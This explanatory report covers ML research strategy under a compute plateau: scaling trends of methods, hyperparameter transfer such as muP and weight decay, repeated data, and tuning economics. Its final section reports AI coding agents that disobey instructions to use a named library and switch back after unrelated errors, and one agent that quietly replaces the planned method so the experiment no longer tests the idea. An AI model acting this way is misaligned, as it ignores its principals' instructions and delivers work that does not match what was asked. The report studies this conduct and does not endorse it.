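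Judging methods first by their ceiling could remain good advice for a while after total compute stops growing, because laboratories can move compute into reinforcement learning from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, which left plenty of room to grow. Beam has much less room because its main reinforcement learning run used more chip time than its pretraining did. The run occupied 10,500 chips for four weeks, while pretraining took 6,144 chips of the same type for slightly less time.

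An idea whose gain rises with scale can also be ahead from the start, which makes the choice easy. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, began training with a shallow network and copied some of its layers partway through to make it deeper. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, their best version gained 1.30× at $10^{18}$ FLOP and 1.55× at $10^{20}$. Using a deeper Transformer from the beginning gained about 1.08× throughout. The growing network did better at every scale they tested, so it would still be the better choice if compute stopped growing at any of them.

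They project a gain of 2.7× at $10^{25}$ FLOP. To test the trend, they trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters on eight times the compute of the largest run in their fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. But they didn't train an ordinary Transformer at that size, so the 1.8× gain they report there relies on an extrapolated baseline.

Bad settings can create a false trend or hide a real one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how signals pass between blocks of the network, and the gain rose from 1.12× to 1.25× over the same range of compute. When they reused the ordinary Transformer's settings instead of tuning new ones, the upward trend disappeared.

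The same problem may explain why the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers over AdamW shrank with model size in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to each model's size and got a steady gain of about 1.4× between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the gain quickly vanished as models grew. They suspect that poor settings for the larger models explain most of the conflicting results, but this remains a guess because the two studies also differ in other ways. If they are right, a researcher who rejected Muon because its advantage shrank with scale would have been misled by poor tuning.

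The trend also depends on whether *scale* means a larger model or a longer training run. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports on two optimizers, Muon and ADANA, that compare roughly like P and Q as runs get longer. Muon needed 1.4 to 1.7 times fewer tokens than AdamW for most training lengths. ADANA did worse than Muon in shorter runs but caught up in longer ones. If a laboratory's training runs stopped getting longer, it would only need to know whether Muon or ADANA is ahead at that length.

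### A ranking that changed between model sizes

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not every method at every size. Li trained the models on grade-school math problems and tested them on 1,319 others, keeping the code, optimizer and learning-rate schedule the same.

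Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on correct answers. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO train it to favour better answers over worse ones. SGRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own correct answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The scoring in the last column also accepts answers in other formats.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, flexible scoring |
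|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO went from last place to first, scoring almost 16 points below supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters and more than 9 points above it at 7 billion. A ladder would not have predicted this, because SimPO was 8 points behind at the smallest size and fell further behind at the next. A researcher who followed that trend would have rejected SimPO with growing confidence.

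The ranking probably did change with scale, but SimPO's rise to the top may be mostly due to answer formatting. Supervised fine-tuning drops from first of these five methods at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion under either kind of scoring. But flexible scoring at 7 billion puts SimPO fourth and DPO first. The low scores at 3 billion also mostly reflect answers in the wrong format, as the starting model scored 62.9% with flexible scoring.

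Random variation between runs is another problem. A software bug had given every run the same data order, so runs with different random seeds came out nearly identical. After fixing the bug, Li repeated the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The standard deviations ranged from 0.2 points for IPO to 1.8 for SimPO, which is small compared with the 16-point gap. At 3 billion, two DPO runs scored 16.5 and 12.4. Li didn't repeat the 7-billion runs, so nobody knows how much their scores vary. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points at that size, but fixing the bug moved SimPO's score at 1.5 billion by almost 5.

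Li also trained the largest models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but Li did not have the resources for full training at 7 billion to check whether the same was true there. Li used the same learning rate at every size, which may not have suited some methods. The results also depended on the test. Five methods that differed by 19 points at 1.5 billion parameters came within 0.54 points of each other on harder mathematics problems.

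Li advises researchers to test methods at the size they will deploy. That advice holds whether or not compute is growing.

### Why trends still matter on a plateau

Experiments are usually smaller than the frontier run, even when that run stops growing. So researchers still have to estimate how well an idea will work at a size they haven't tested, and the trend in its gain across smaller runs can help.

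Reflection's researchers sorted English web pages into 20 groups by quality and tested how many of the best groups to keep. The smallest models did best with the top three, and the largest ones they tested did best with the top six. Beam's training run would be much longer, so they kept nine. Stopping at six would have ignored the trend, a mistake even if Beam were the last large model anyone trained. Growth matters for the next model, because a laboratory planning a larger successor might keep more than nine groups, while one planning another run of the same size has no reason to.

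Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such extrapolations in *ArchSpace*. They built a public ladder for comparing network designs at five amounts of compute between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP. They fitted curves to two designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, then trained models with up to about ten times as much compute. Every loss was within 0.5% of the prediction.

That accuracy is impressive, but it may not be enough to choose between P and Q. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute, so an error of 0.5% could mean about 10%. Qwen3.5 did up to 0.3% better than predicted and OLMo3 up to 0.5% worse, so a comparison between them at these sizes could be off by 0.8% in loss, or about 16% in compute. That is several times the difference between P and Q.

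How well small experiments predict larger ones also depends on the method. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares ways of choosing small experiments and fitting curves to them to predict results at 20 times the compute of the largest experiment. It uses a statistical model of real training runs in place of new ones. No single combination worked best for both language models and models that connect images with text.

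Comparing ideas at one small model size can predict which will work better at a larger size as well as extrapolating a trend does. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with up to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the datasets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets was better for the largest models about 80% of the time, although the largest models used about 44 times as much compute. None of the eight methods tested for extrapolating from several sizes made better decisions for the same compute. However, the study judged datasets by benchmark scores, which are noisier than loss, and even its largest models were small.

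### When experiment compute is frozen too

In a frontier-run plateau, a laboratory could eventually measure P and Q directly. Suppose its largest tests use one-fifteenth as much compute as its frontier run. If its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the tests keep the same share of it, they reach the size of the frontier run in about three years. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, as in a price-rate plateau, closing a gap of that size takes about eight years.

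In a total plateau the gap stays, and researchers must choose between larger tests and more tests. On a ladder with three sizes a tenfold step apart, the largest model uses 90% of the compute, so dropping the two smaller models saves only 10%. Dropping the largest lets the laboratory test ten times as many ideas, but it then has to extrapolate ten times further. The findings of Magnusson and colleagues suggest a compromise: rank many ideas at one moderate size and test only the best few at the largest. This would probably eliminate Q early, which is the right decision if compute stays flat but a serious mistake if growth resumes.

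Small gains would be no easier to detect if compute stopped growing. If a single test has a standard deviation of 2.5%, recognising a 1% gain takes about 25 tests. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun could run that many because each took minutes or seconds, but a laboratory testing models with billions of parameters rarely could.

Tuning would take up much of the fixed budget. Wang and colleagues used about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to find good settings for a 1-billion-parameter model, more than ten times the compute needed to train it once. Their platform lets researchers save compute by reusing the baseline's settings. Reuse works best for ideas that resemble the baseline, and Chen and colleagues showed that it can hide a gain that grows with scale if a design needs different settings. A laboratory short of experiment compute would therefore tend to keep refining its existing design, even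 if a less familiar one would do better at the same size.

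## Trusting settings tuned on small models

Researchers use formulas to set the hyperparameters of a frontier run based on those tuned on small models, a practice called hyperparameter transfer. Each formula covers one kind of change, such as a wider network or a longer run. The best-tested formula covers width, and it would be less useful if models stopped getting wider.

### Why the best learning rate changes with width

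A network's width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trained small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across these widths, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly in the widest one.

To see why, consider one output of a layer with $n$ inputs:

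$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose each input $x_i$ has a size of about 1. Before training, the weights $w_i$ are random, so the terms $w_i x_i$ partly cancel and their sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Starting weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore keep the size of $y$ near 1 at any width.

The changes made during training are not random, because the optimizer calculates them from the inputs. They line up with the inputs, so the terms add up instead of cancelling. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, which gives

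$$\Delta y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta w_i\, x_i \approx \eta n$$

Doubling the width doubles the effect of a step. To keep the effect constant, the learning rate has to fall as the width rises:

$$\eta = \eta_0\,\frac{n_0}{n}$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the best rate at width $n_0$. A rate tuned at width 256 is divided by 16 at width 4,096.

Lowering the rate for the whole network would create a new problem. The first layer of a language model looks up a list of numbers for each token, and the effect of a step on those numbers doesn't grow with width. A much lower rate would leave them almost untrained. Maximal update parametrization (muP), the method of Yang and colleagues, therefore has a separate rule for each kind of layer. For Adam, the rules are:

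| Layer | Variance of the starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer and biases | Does not depend on width | Does not depend on width |
| Hidden layers | Proportional to $1/n$ | Proportional to $1/n$ |
| Output layer | Proportional to $1/n^2$, instead of the usual $1/n$ | Proportional to $1/n$ |

Transformers also require dividing attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors instead of by its square root.

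In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues tuned settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model did better than the published GPT-3 of the same size on most tests and about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter one. But it also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision, so the settings may not explain the whole gain.

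### What keeps the rate in place

The derivation assumes that weights stay unrelated to the inputs while updates stay aligned with them. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, checked both assumptions during the training of language models. For a layer $Y = WX$, they write the relative change in the output as

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = \frac{a_{\Delta W}}{a_W}\cdot\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}, \qquad a_W = \frac{\|Y\|}{\|W\|\,\|X\|}, \qquad a_{\Delta W} = \frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|X\|}$$

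The bars denote overall size, and the two $a$ terms measure how well the weights and the updates line up with the inputs. Under muP's assumptions, $a_{\Delta W}$ is constant and $a_W$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio $a_{\Delta W}/a_W$ therefore grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so wider networks need smaller relative updates.

Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks, so both then needed relative updates of the same size. One cause is batch size. Their batches contained about a million tokens, while their layers had at most 6,144 inputs, so the effect of a step on any one token came mostly from the other tokens in the batch.

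Weight decay makes up for the failed assumption. At each step, the common form of AdamW multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The size of the updates relative to the weights eventually settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If researchers divide the learning rate by 16 and multiply the weight decay by 16, the product stays the same, and so does the relative size of later updates. If they leave the weight decay unchanged, the wide network's updates become too small. In tests on models with up to a billion parameters, trained on up to 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well only when the weight decay was increased to keep the product constant.

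On this account, muP's lower learning rate mainly makes the start of training gentler, and Kosson and colleagues sometimes got the same benefit from a longer, exponential warm-up. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also finds that muP works although its assumptions fail, but attributes this to the input layer's learning rate. Changing that rate alone made the usual setup transfer about as well as muP. Both explanations could be right, since a learning rate low enough for the hidden layers can be too low for the input layer.

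muP can still be a good recipe, but with standard weight decay, its settings transfer less well from small models to large ones as training gets longer. A laboratory could therefore test its settings in short runs and still choose badly for a long one.

### Depth, batch size and new data

Adding layers causes a similar problem to adding width. Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so with more blocks the total changes more at each training step. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, multiplied each block's output by $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With $\alpha = 1$ and matching changes to other settings, the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 layers to 128, whereas with muP alone it changed. For models with 1.9 billion parameters, the new rule saved 12% of the compute at the best combination of width and depth, and 34% in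 a narrow model with 179 layers.

Depth rules are less settled than the width rule. Dey and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.5$ failed, but *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) reports good transfer with both values. It notes that the earlier code used one of Adam's settings in a way the accompanying paper advised against, which may explain the difference.

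A rule that adjusts settings for a model's depth mostly saves researchers from searching for the best learning rate again at each depth. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate for a variant of Muon fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as models grew from 8 to 24 layers. With a depth rule, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. Once the learning rate was tuned, the lowest loss was about the same with or without the rule, but a poorly chosen rate did more harm in deeper models. Raising the rate from its best value to 0.020 added 0.023 to the loss with 8 layers and 0.098 with 20.

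When Mlodozeniec and colleagues increase the batch size by some factor, they multiply both the learning rate and the weight decay by the square root of that factor. In their tests, this kept the best base learning rate the same, though they expect the rule to fail for very large batches.

No formula covers how settings should change when the data changes. *Tensor Programs V* excludes weight decay and other safeguards against overfitting from its list of transferable settings, because the right amount depends on the amount of data as well as model size. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) describes image models that learned too little when muP carried their settings from one dataset to another, which Yang and colleagues never recommended. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of training with scarce text, tuned a model with 150 million parameters and transferred the settings to larger ones. This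 sacrificed little performance at 380 and 600 million parameters, but at 1.43 billion the learning rate no longer transferred, although the weight decay still did.

### Longer runs

Based on small experiments, Yang and colleagues had listed training time among the things that could change without retuning their settings. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024), Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues tested this in more than 250 training runs, using models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and up to 800 billion tokens. The best learning rate fell steadily as the number of training tokens grew, with or without muP. They estimated that Meta's first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on a trillion tokens, used a learning rate more than 2.5 times too high.

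Reflection AI built this into the formula that sets Beam's learning rate:

$$\eta^{*} = K\,N^{-a}\,D^{-0.32}\,B^{0.5}$$

$N$ is the number of active parameters, excluding the embedding and output layers, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $B$ is the batch size. The researchers took the exponent 0.32 from Bjorck and colleagues and confirmed it in their own study. They fitted $K$ and $a$ to sweeps on the smaller models in their scaling ladder.

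Training on ten times as many tokens therefore requires multiplying the learning rate by $10^{-0.32}$, or about 0.48. Beam's peak rate was about 0.00076. For the same model and batch size with ten times the tokens, the formula gives about 0.00037.

The weight decay follows a similar formula with an exponent of 0.64, twice the learning rate's, because Reflection AI sets weight decay in proportion to the square of the learning rate. This also means that testing six learning rates takes only six runs at each model size, rather than the 36 needed to try each one with six different weight decays.

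Researchers disagree about the exponent. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) uses one third and finds one half too large, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues find that one half fits almost perfectly. The disagreement matters more as runs get longer:

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Share of the rate for 10× tokens | Share for 100× tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Bjorck and colleagues, larger models; Reflection AI | 0.48 | 0.23 |
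| 0.33 | *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | Mlodozeniec and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| About 0.7 | Calculated from Bjorck and colleagues' 50-million-parameter model | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Model size may explain part of it. Bjorck and colleagues trust 0.32 only for models with at least 760 million parameters, because their smallest models needed a steeper reduction in learning rate as runs got longer. So a lab that measured the effect of run length on very small models and applied the result to a large one would cut its learning rate too much.

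Learning rates can transfer well across both model size and run length. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. At each token count, the same learning rate was best for both models, and that rate fell slightly as the token count rose. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) combines muP with a cube-root rule for run length, so researchers can calculate a learning rate for any width and duration without more tuning.

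A formula can also predict well for the wrong reason. On Reflection AI's ladder, model size and run length rise together in a fixed ratio. If the exponent for run length were wrong, the fitted exponent for size would compensate, and the predictions would still be right for larger models with the same ratio. The error would show up only when someone lengthened a run without enlarging the model. Reflection AI guarded against this by studying run length separately.

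### What changes when models stop growing

A laboratory that repeated its last frontier run with the same design, data and length would not need to transfer settings from small models, because it would already have settings that worked. The risk comes from changing the design, data or length in the hope of further progress.

Suppose a laboratory keeps its model at the same width and trains it on ten times as much text. The width formula gives the old learning rate, because $n/n_0$ hasn't changed. That rate is about twice as high as it should be, according to Beam's formula.

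In a compute plateau, though, a laboratory that took the extra compute from other work would need the full correction. If it stayed within the same budget, ten times the text would mean a model a tenth as large. Bjorck and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls with model size to the power 0.23, so the smaller model would allow a rate 1.7 times as high. Multiplying by the 0.48 correction for the extra text gives 0.81, a reduction of only about a fifth. The two changes nearly cancel, but the laboratory would have to account for both. If it used only the width formula, it would roughly double the learning rate in the hidden layers without correcting for the extra text.

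The main studies of how settings transfer across width, depth and run length all measured ordinary training on fixed data, not reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues warn that transfer may not be enough even for fine-tuning on a small dataset. If a plateau led other laboratories to put more chip time into reinforcement learning than into pretraining, as Reflection AI did with Beam, they would be using most of their training compute on a method for which nobody has established a transfer rule.

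### Repeated data

The largest known error from copying a standard setting occurs when training on repeated text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best model on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, models memorised the text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of passes.

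They then tuned the weight decay as well:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes over the text | Weight decay | Learning rate × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |

The best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss kept falling as models grew.

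The last column multiplies the two published settings. The product varies only twofold between model sizes, and Kosson and colleagues recommend keeping it constant when transferring settings across widths. Settings tuned on the 150-million-parameter model might therefore have worked reasonably well on the largest one, provided that both models trained repeatedly on the same text. The usual value of 0.1 seems to have failed because it came from training on mostly fresh text.

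Applying Beam's formula here would make things worse. Sixteen passes over the text make a run sixteen times as long as one pass, so the formula would cut weight decay to about a sixth. But Kim and colleagues' smaller models, which made sixteen passes, needed 8 to 16 times more weight decay than usual. Reflection AI never proposed using the formula this way. Beam made only 1.7 passes over its text on average and had about a thousand training tokens per active parameter, whereas Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters per token of text.

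Kim and colleagues also assume abundant compute, with pretraining compute growing about fourfold a year while web text grows 3%. If compute stopped growing, text would stop getting scarcer relative to compute, and few frontier runs would need sixteen passes over all available data. The finding is more relevant to small, valuable collections of text. In a test on mathematical text, a group of models that repeated 4 billion tokens did better than a standard model trained on 73 billion.

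The best number of times to repeat training data can also change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) mixed a 100-million-token collection with ordinary web text, so that the collection always made up 80% of training. When the collection was derived from Wikipedia, 36 passes over it gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave the lower loss, by 0.139.

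They found the same kind of reversal with a collection of mathematical and scientific text. Sixteen passes beat eight at 50 million parameters but lost to eight at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, eight passes won all twelve paired comparisons, by about half a unit of loss on average. Four passes did worse than eight.

More passes also meant more web text and a longer learning-rate schedule, so the result compares whole training plans, not repetition alone. Still, Kim and colleagues also found that the best number of passes fell from 16 to 8 as their models grew, even with weight decay tuned each time. Larger models memorise more easily, which would explain both results. Wang and Kanamori mention another study in which larger models did best with slightly more repetition, but that study kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed.

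Small models still helped narrow the choice. Wang and Kanamori used loss curves from models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to pick three of seven repetition counts for a larger model. On medical and legal text, the three included the best of the seven at both 200 and 520 million parameters. They estimate that this procedure, including the small runs, uses 66% less compute than testing all seven counts at 520 million parameters.

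### When tuning at full size pays

Suppose a laboratory plans $k$ more runs of the same size. A full-size sweep would cost as much compute as $m$ of those runs, and the better settings would save a share $s$ of the compute in each later run. Without the sweep, the laboratory spends $k$ runs' worth of compute. With it, the total is $m + k(1-s)$. The sweep pays if

$$m < ks$$

While compute grows, each frontier run is larger than the one before, so $k$ is about 1. The share $s$ is always below 1, so a sweep that takes at least as much compute as one full run can't save as much as it uses. This is the best argument for transfer, and a plateau weakens it by raising $k$.

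A result from Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggests how large $s$ could be. They tuned separate settings for each type of layer in a 50-million-parameter model and used them in a run with several hundred times the compute. The large model trained 1.32 times as fast as one with a single well-tuned value for each setting, a saving of about 24%. This is an optimistic estimate for a full-size sweep, because tuning a small model was enough to get it. The extra saving from retuning at full size is probably smaller, and *Mix, Don't Tune* found it negligible at 380 and 600 million parameters.

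The table gives the number of later runs needed before tuning saves more compute than it uses. The first compute column uses the 7% from Yang and colleagues' GPT-3 test. The second assumes six full-size models, each trained on a tenth of the tokens.

| Share saved per run | Tuning a small model ($m = 0.07$) | Six short runs ($m = 0.6$) | Six full runs ($m = 6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 13 | 121 |
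| 10% | 1 | 7 | 61 |
| 24% | 1 | 3 | 26 |

A laboratory that does two full-size runs a year might use six runs' worth of compute on a sweep that cuts the compute needed for each later run by 24%. In a total plateau, the sweep would take 26 runs, or 13 years, to save as much compute as it used. In a frontier-run plateau, the number of full-size runs could grow with total compute. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the laboratory would reach 26 runs during the fourth year. By then it would probably have changed its data, optimizer or network design, and the old settings might no longer be the best.

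Short runs at full size are a compromise that takes less compute, but the researchers still have to adjust the learning rate for ten times as many tokens. The exponents of 0.32 and 0.5 give learning rates that differ by a factor of 1.5. The best shape for the schedule also depends on run length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 ways of lowering the learning rate at five run lengths, and the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one.

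A laboratory that trains several similar models anyway can instead give each one a slightly different learning rate and compare the results. In that case, $m$ is only the compute wasted in the runs with worse settings. Random variation could hide small differences between the settings.

Transferring settings from a small model is still the starting point that takes the least compute, whether or not growth continues. Tuning the small model takes 7% of the compute of a full-size run, so the next run makes up for it if the better settings save more than that. The percentage falls as the target model gets larger. Full-size tests are more worthwhile for settings that are known to transfer badly, such as the number of repetitions. In Wang and Kanamori's 520-million-parameter model, using eight passes instead of sixteen halved the training tokens and also lowered the loss. Testing four, eight and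 sixteen passes takes as much compute as 1.75 sixteen-pass runs. Saving at least half the compute on each later run makes up for the test by the fourth run.

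## How the rules could reach AI researchers through text and code

Human researchers learned to plan for larger runs as their own runs grew, whereas a language model that does research has mostly read about that growth. It could pick up the rules of thumb from papers and commentary in its training text, from code and default settings, or from papers it looks up while it works. All three sources depend on what researchers choose to publish. Judge models trained on citations or benchmark results could reinforce the rules.

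### What researchers leave out

A lot of the literature is about methods that did best while compute grew. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as runs got larger, so researchers kept testing and explaining the Transformer and writing code for it. If a method's advantage shrank with scale, researchers had less reason to write about it, even if the method would still suit someone whose runs stay the same size.

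Most failed attempts go unrecorded. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the compute used to develop and train Olmo 3, a family of openly documented language models. Development, which includes failed runs, tuning and comparisons between designs, took 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, and final training runs took the other 18%. Developers almost never report how much compute development takes.

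Much of that development work was useful, so the 82% doesn't measure failure. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) used detailed logs to separate failures from useful work for Moshi, a speech model. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute, while training the final models took less than 4%. The ratio of total to final compute also depended on how new the design was. It was about 6.5 for Moshi's fairly standard language model and about 40 for the main speech model. Someone who knew only how much compute the final runs used would therefore underestimate the total for an unfamiliar design much more than for a familiar one. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute for experiments could then start projects it can't finish.

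Missing failures can also make risky bets look safer than they are. Suppose researchers make 100 bets on methods that need much more compute and 100 attempts at small savings, and publish 90% of their successes and 10% of their failures. The numbers are made up:

| Kind of project | Real successes out of 100 | Published successes | Published failures | Success rate in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
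| Bets on more compute | 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Small savings | 60 | 54 | 4 | 93% |

The small savings work three times as often as the big bets, but in the papers they appear to work only 1.3 times as often. A system that learned from those papers might conclude that the big bets are almost as safe and bring larger gains.

Publishing every failure would make the success rates accurate for the past, but some of the 20 successful bets worked only because compute kept growing. To identify them, a reader would need to know how much compute each attempt used and when the method overtook its rivals.

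### Papers and commentary in the training text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict research papers, blog posts and forum arguments, so it becomes likely to repeat advice that appears in them often. If someone asks the model which of two ideas to develop, it might recommend the one whose gain rises with scale, and give the usual reasons, without accounting for whether a larger training run is coming.

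Nobody seems to have measured that behaviour, but mathematicians have described something similar. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using GPT-5 on an open problem about sets of whole numbers, where it supplied a key step of the proof. But they also found that models often miss simple examples that rule out an approach, and are "overly confident in the power of existing methods". They don't find this surprising, because mathematicians rarely write down why an obvious strategy fails.

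Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, quote the remark and apply it to machine learning, where models also lack records of failed attempts. The comparison is reasonable, because so little of the work on Olmo 3 and Moshi would normally be published. But the original remark is an impression of a 2025 model working in another field, so it is better support for the explanation that models don't learn about failures nobody wrote up than for any claim about how current AI researchers behave.

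### Code and default settings

Code records what researchers chose but often leaves out why. For example, Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay was far too low when they trained models repeatedly on the same text. An AI researcher that copied the usual value from a training script into such a run would find nothing in the script to indicate the problem.

Trehan and Chopra saw agents keep using familiar code even when told not to. They built a pipeline of six agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Code writing and running the experiments. They used the pipeline to try to turn four machine learning ideas into papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

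One of the failed projects needed a simulator for the card game Hanabi. The agent kept choosing a well-known library that is no longer maintained, despite instructions to use an alternative. After an unrelated error, it attributed the error to the replacement library and switched back to the old one. Claude Code also kept using an outdated command for the cloud service that ran the experiments, although the researchers had given it the current documentation. Naming specific libraries at the execution stage helped, but the agent often went back to the old versions after an error.

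Another project was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a planner that searches through possible actions. Training was so slow that it finished less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. The agent then dropped the search and switched to actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, because it was much more efficient. The agent was responding to scarce compute, and switching to a method that needs less of it is often sensible, but the experiment no longer tested the original idea. If AI researchers did this regularly on a compute plateau, they would rarely test unfamiliar methods fairly.

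The evidence is limited to four ideas, and the researchers identified the failures by observation, without controlled comparisons. Newer models have also replaced the ones they used.

A larger study found similar habits in still older models. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library, but didn't say which one. The models used NumPy, a very popular library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. Some of those uses may have been reasonable, since a task can have several good solutions. But each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks.

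Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best libraries for a project, and the rankings only weakly matched the libraries the models used when they wrote the code. An AI researcher might likewise answer a question about flat compute well and then write a training script that assumes compute will grow.

Familiar defaults can save compute too. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), an agent tuned 16 settings for a small image classifier in three separate tuning runs. Two of them ended with identical settings, including the AdamW optimizer, and one reached those settings after about four training runs. The random search used for comparison took 30. All three tuning runs began from the same settings, so the agreement could come from that shared starting point rather than from training text. If it does come from training text, the agent's prior knowledge was very useful when compute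 was limited.

### Papers found during the work

Many AI researchers search the literature before they propose an idea, which can correct old habits. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), an earlier agent called MLE-STAR searches the web to counteract agents' reliance on familiar, outdated models. But if a search favours highly cited papers, it will tend to return methods that did well while compute was growing, and an agent may build on them.

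*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of papers in a prompt affects the research ideas LLMs generate. The researchers had ten open-weight models generate 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics. Some prompts contained only the topic, while others added the titles and abstracts of eight papers, chosen in one of five ways, such as by similarity to the topic or number of citations.

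To find out which papers influenced an idea, they removed one paper at a time and recalculated the probability of each token in the finished text. A paper's score for one part of an idea is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\!\left(\pi_j,\ \pi_j^{-k}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in that part, $\pi_j$ is the model's set of probabilities for token $j$ with all eight papers in the prompt, and $\pi_j^{-k}$ is the same without paper $k$. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. Wang and colleagues calculated this for each idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan.

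In 79.3% of the ideas, one or two papers had the highest scores across all four parts. When a model produced several ideas from the same eight papers, about 40% of pairs of ideas had the same highest-scoring paper for a given part, compared with 12.5% if each paper were equally likely to score highest. The first paper in the list received 22% to 35% of the total score, even after the papers were shuffled. A search tool that listed the most-cited papers first would therefore probably give them extra influence.

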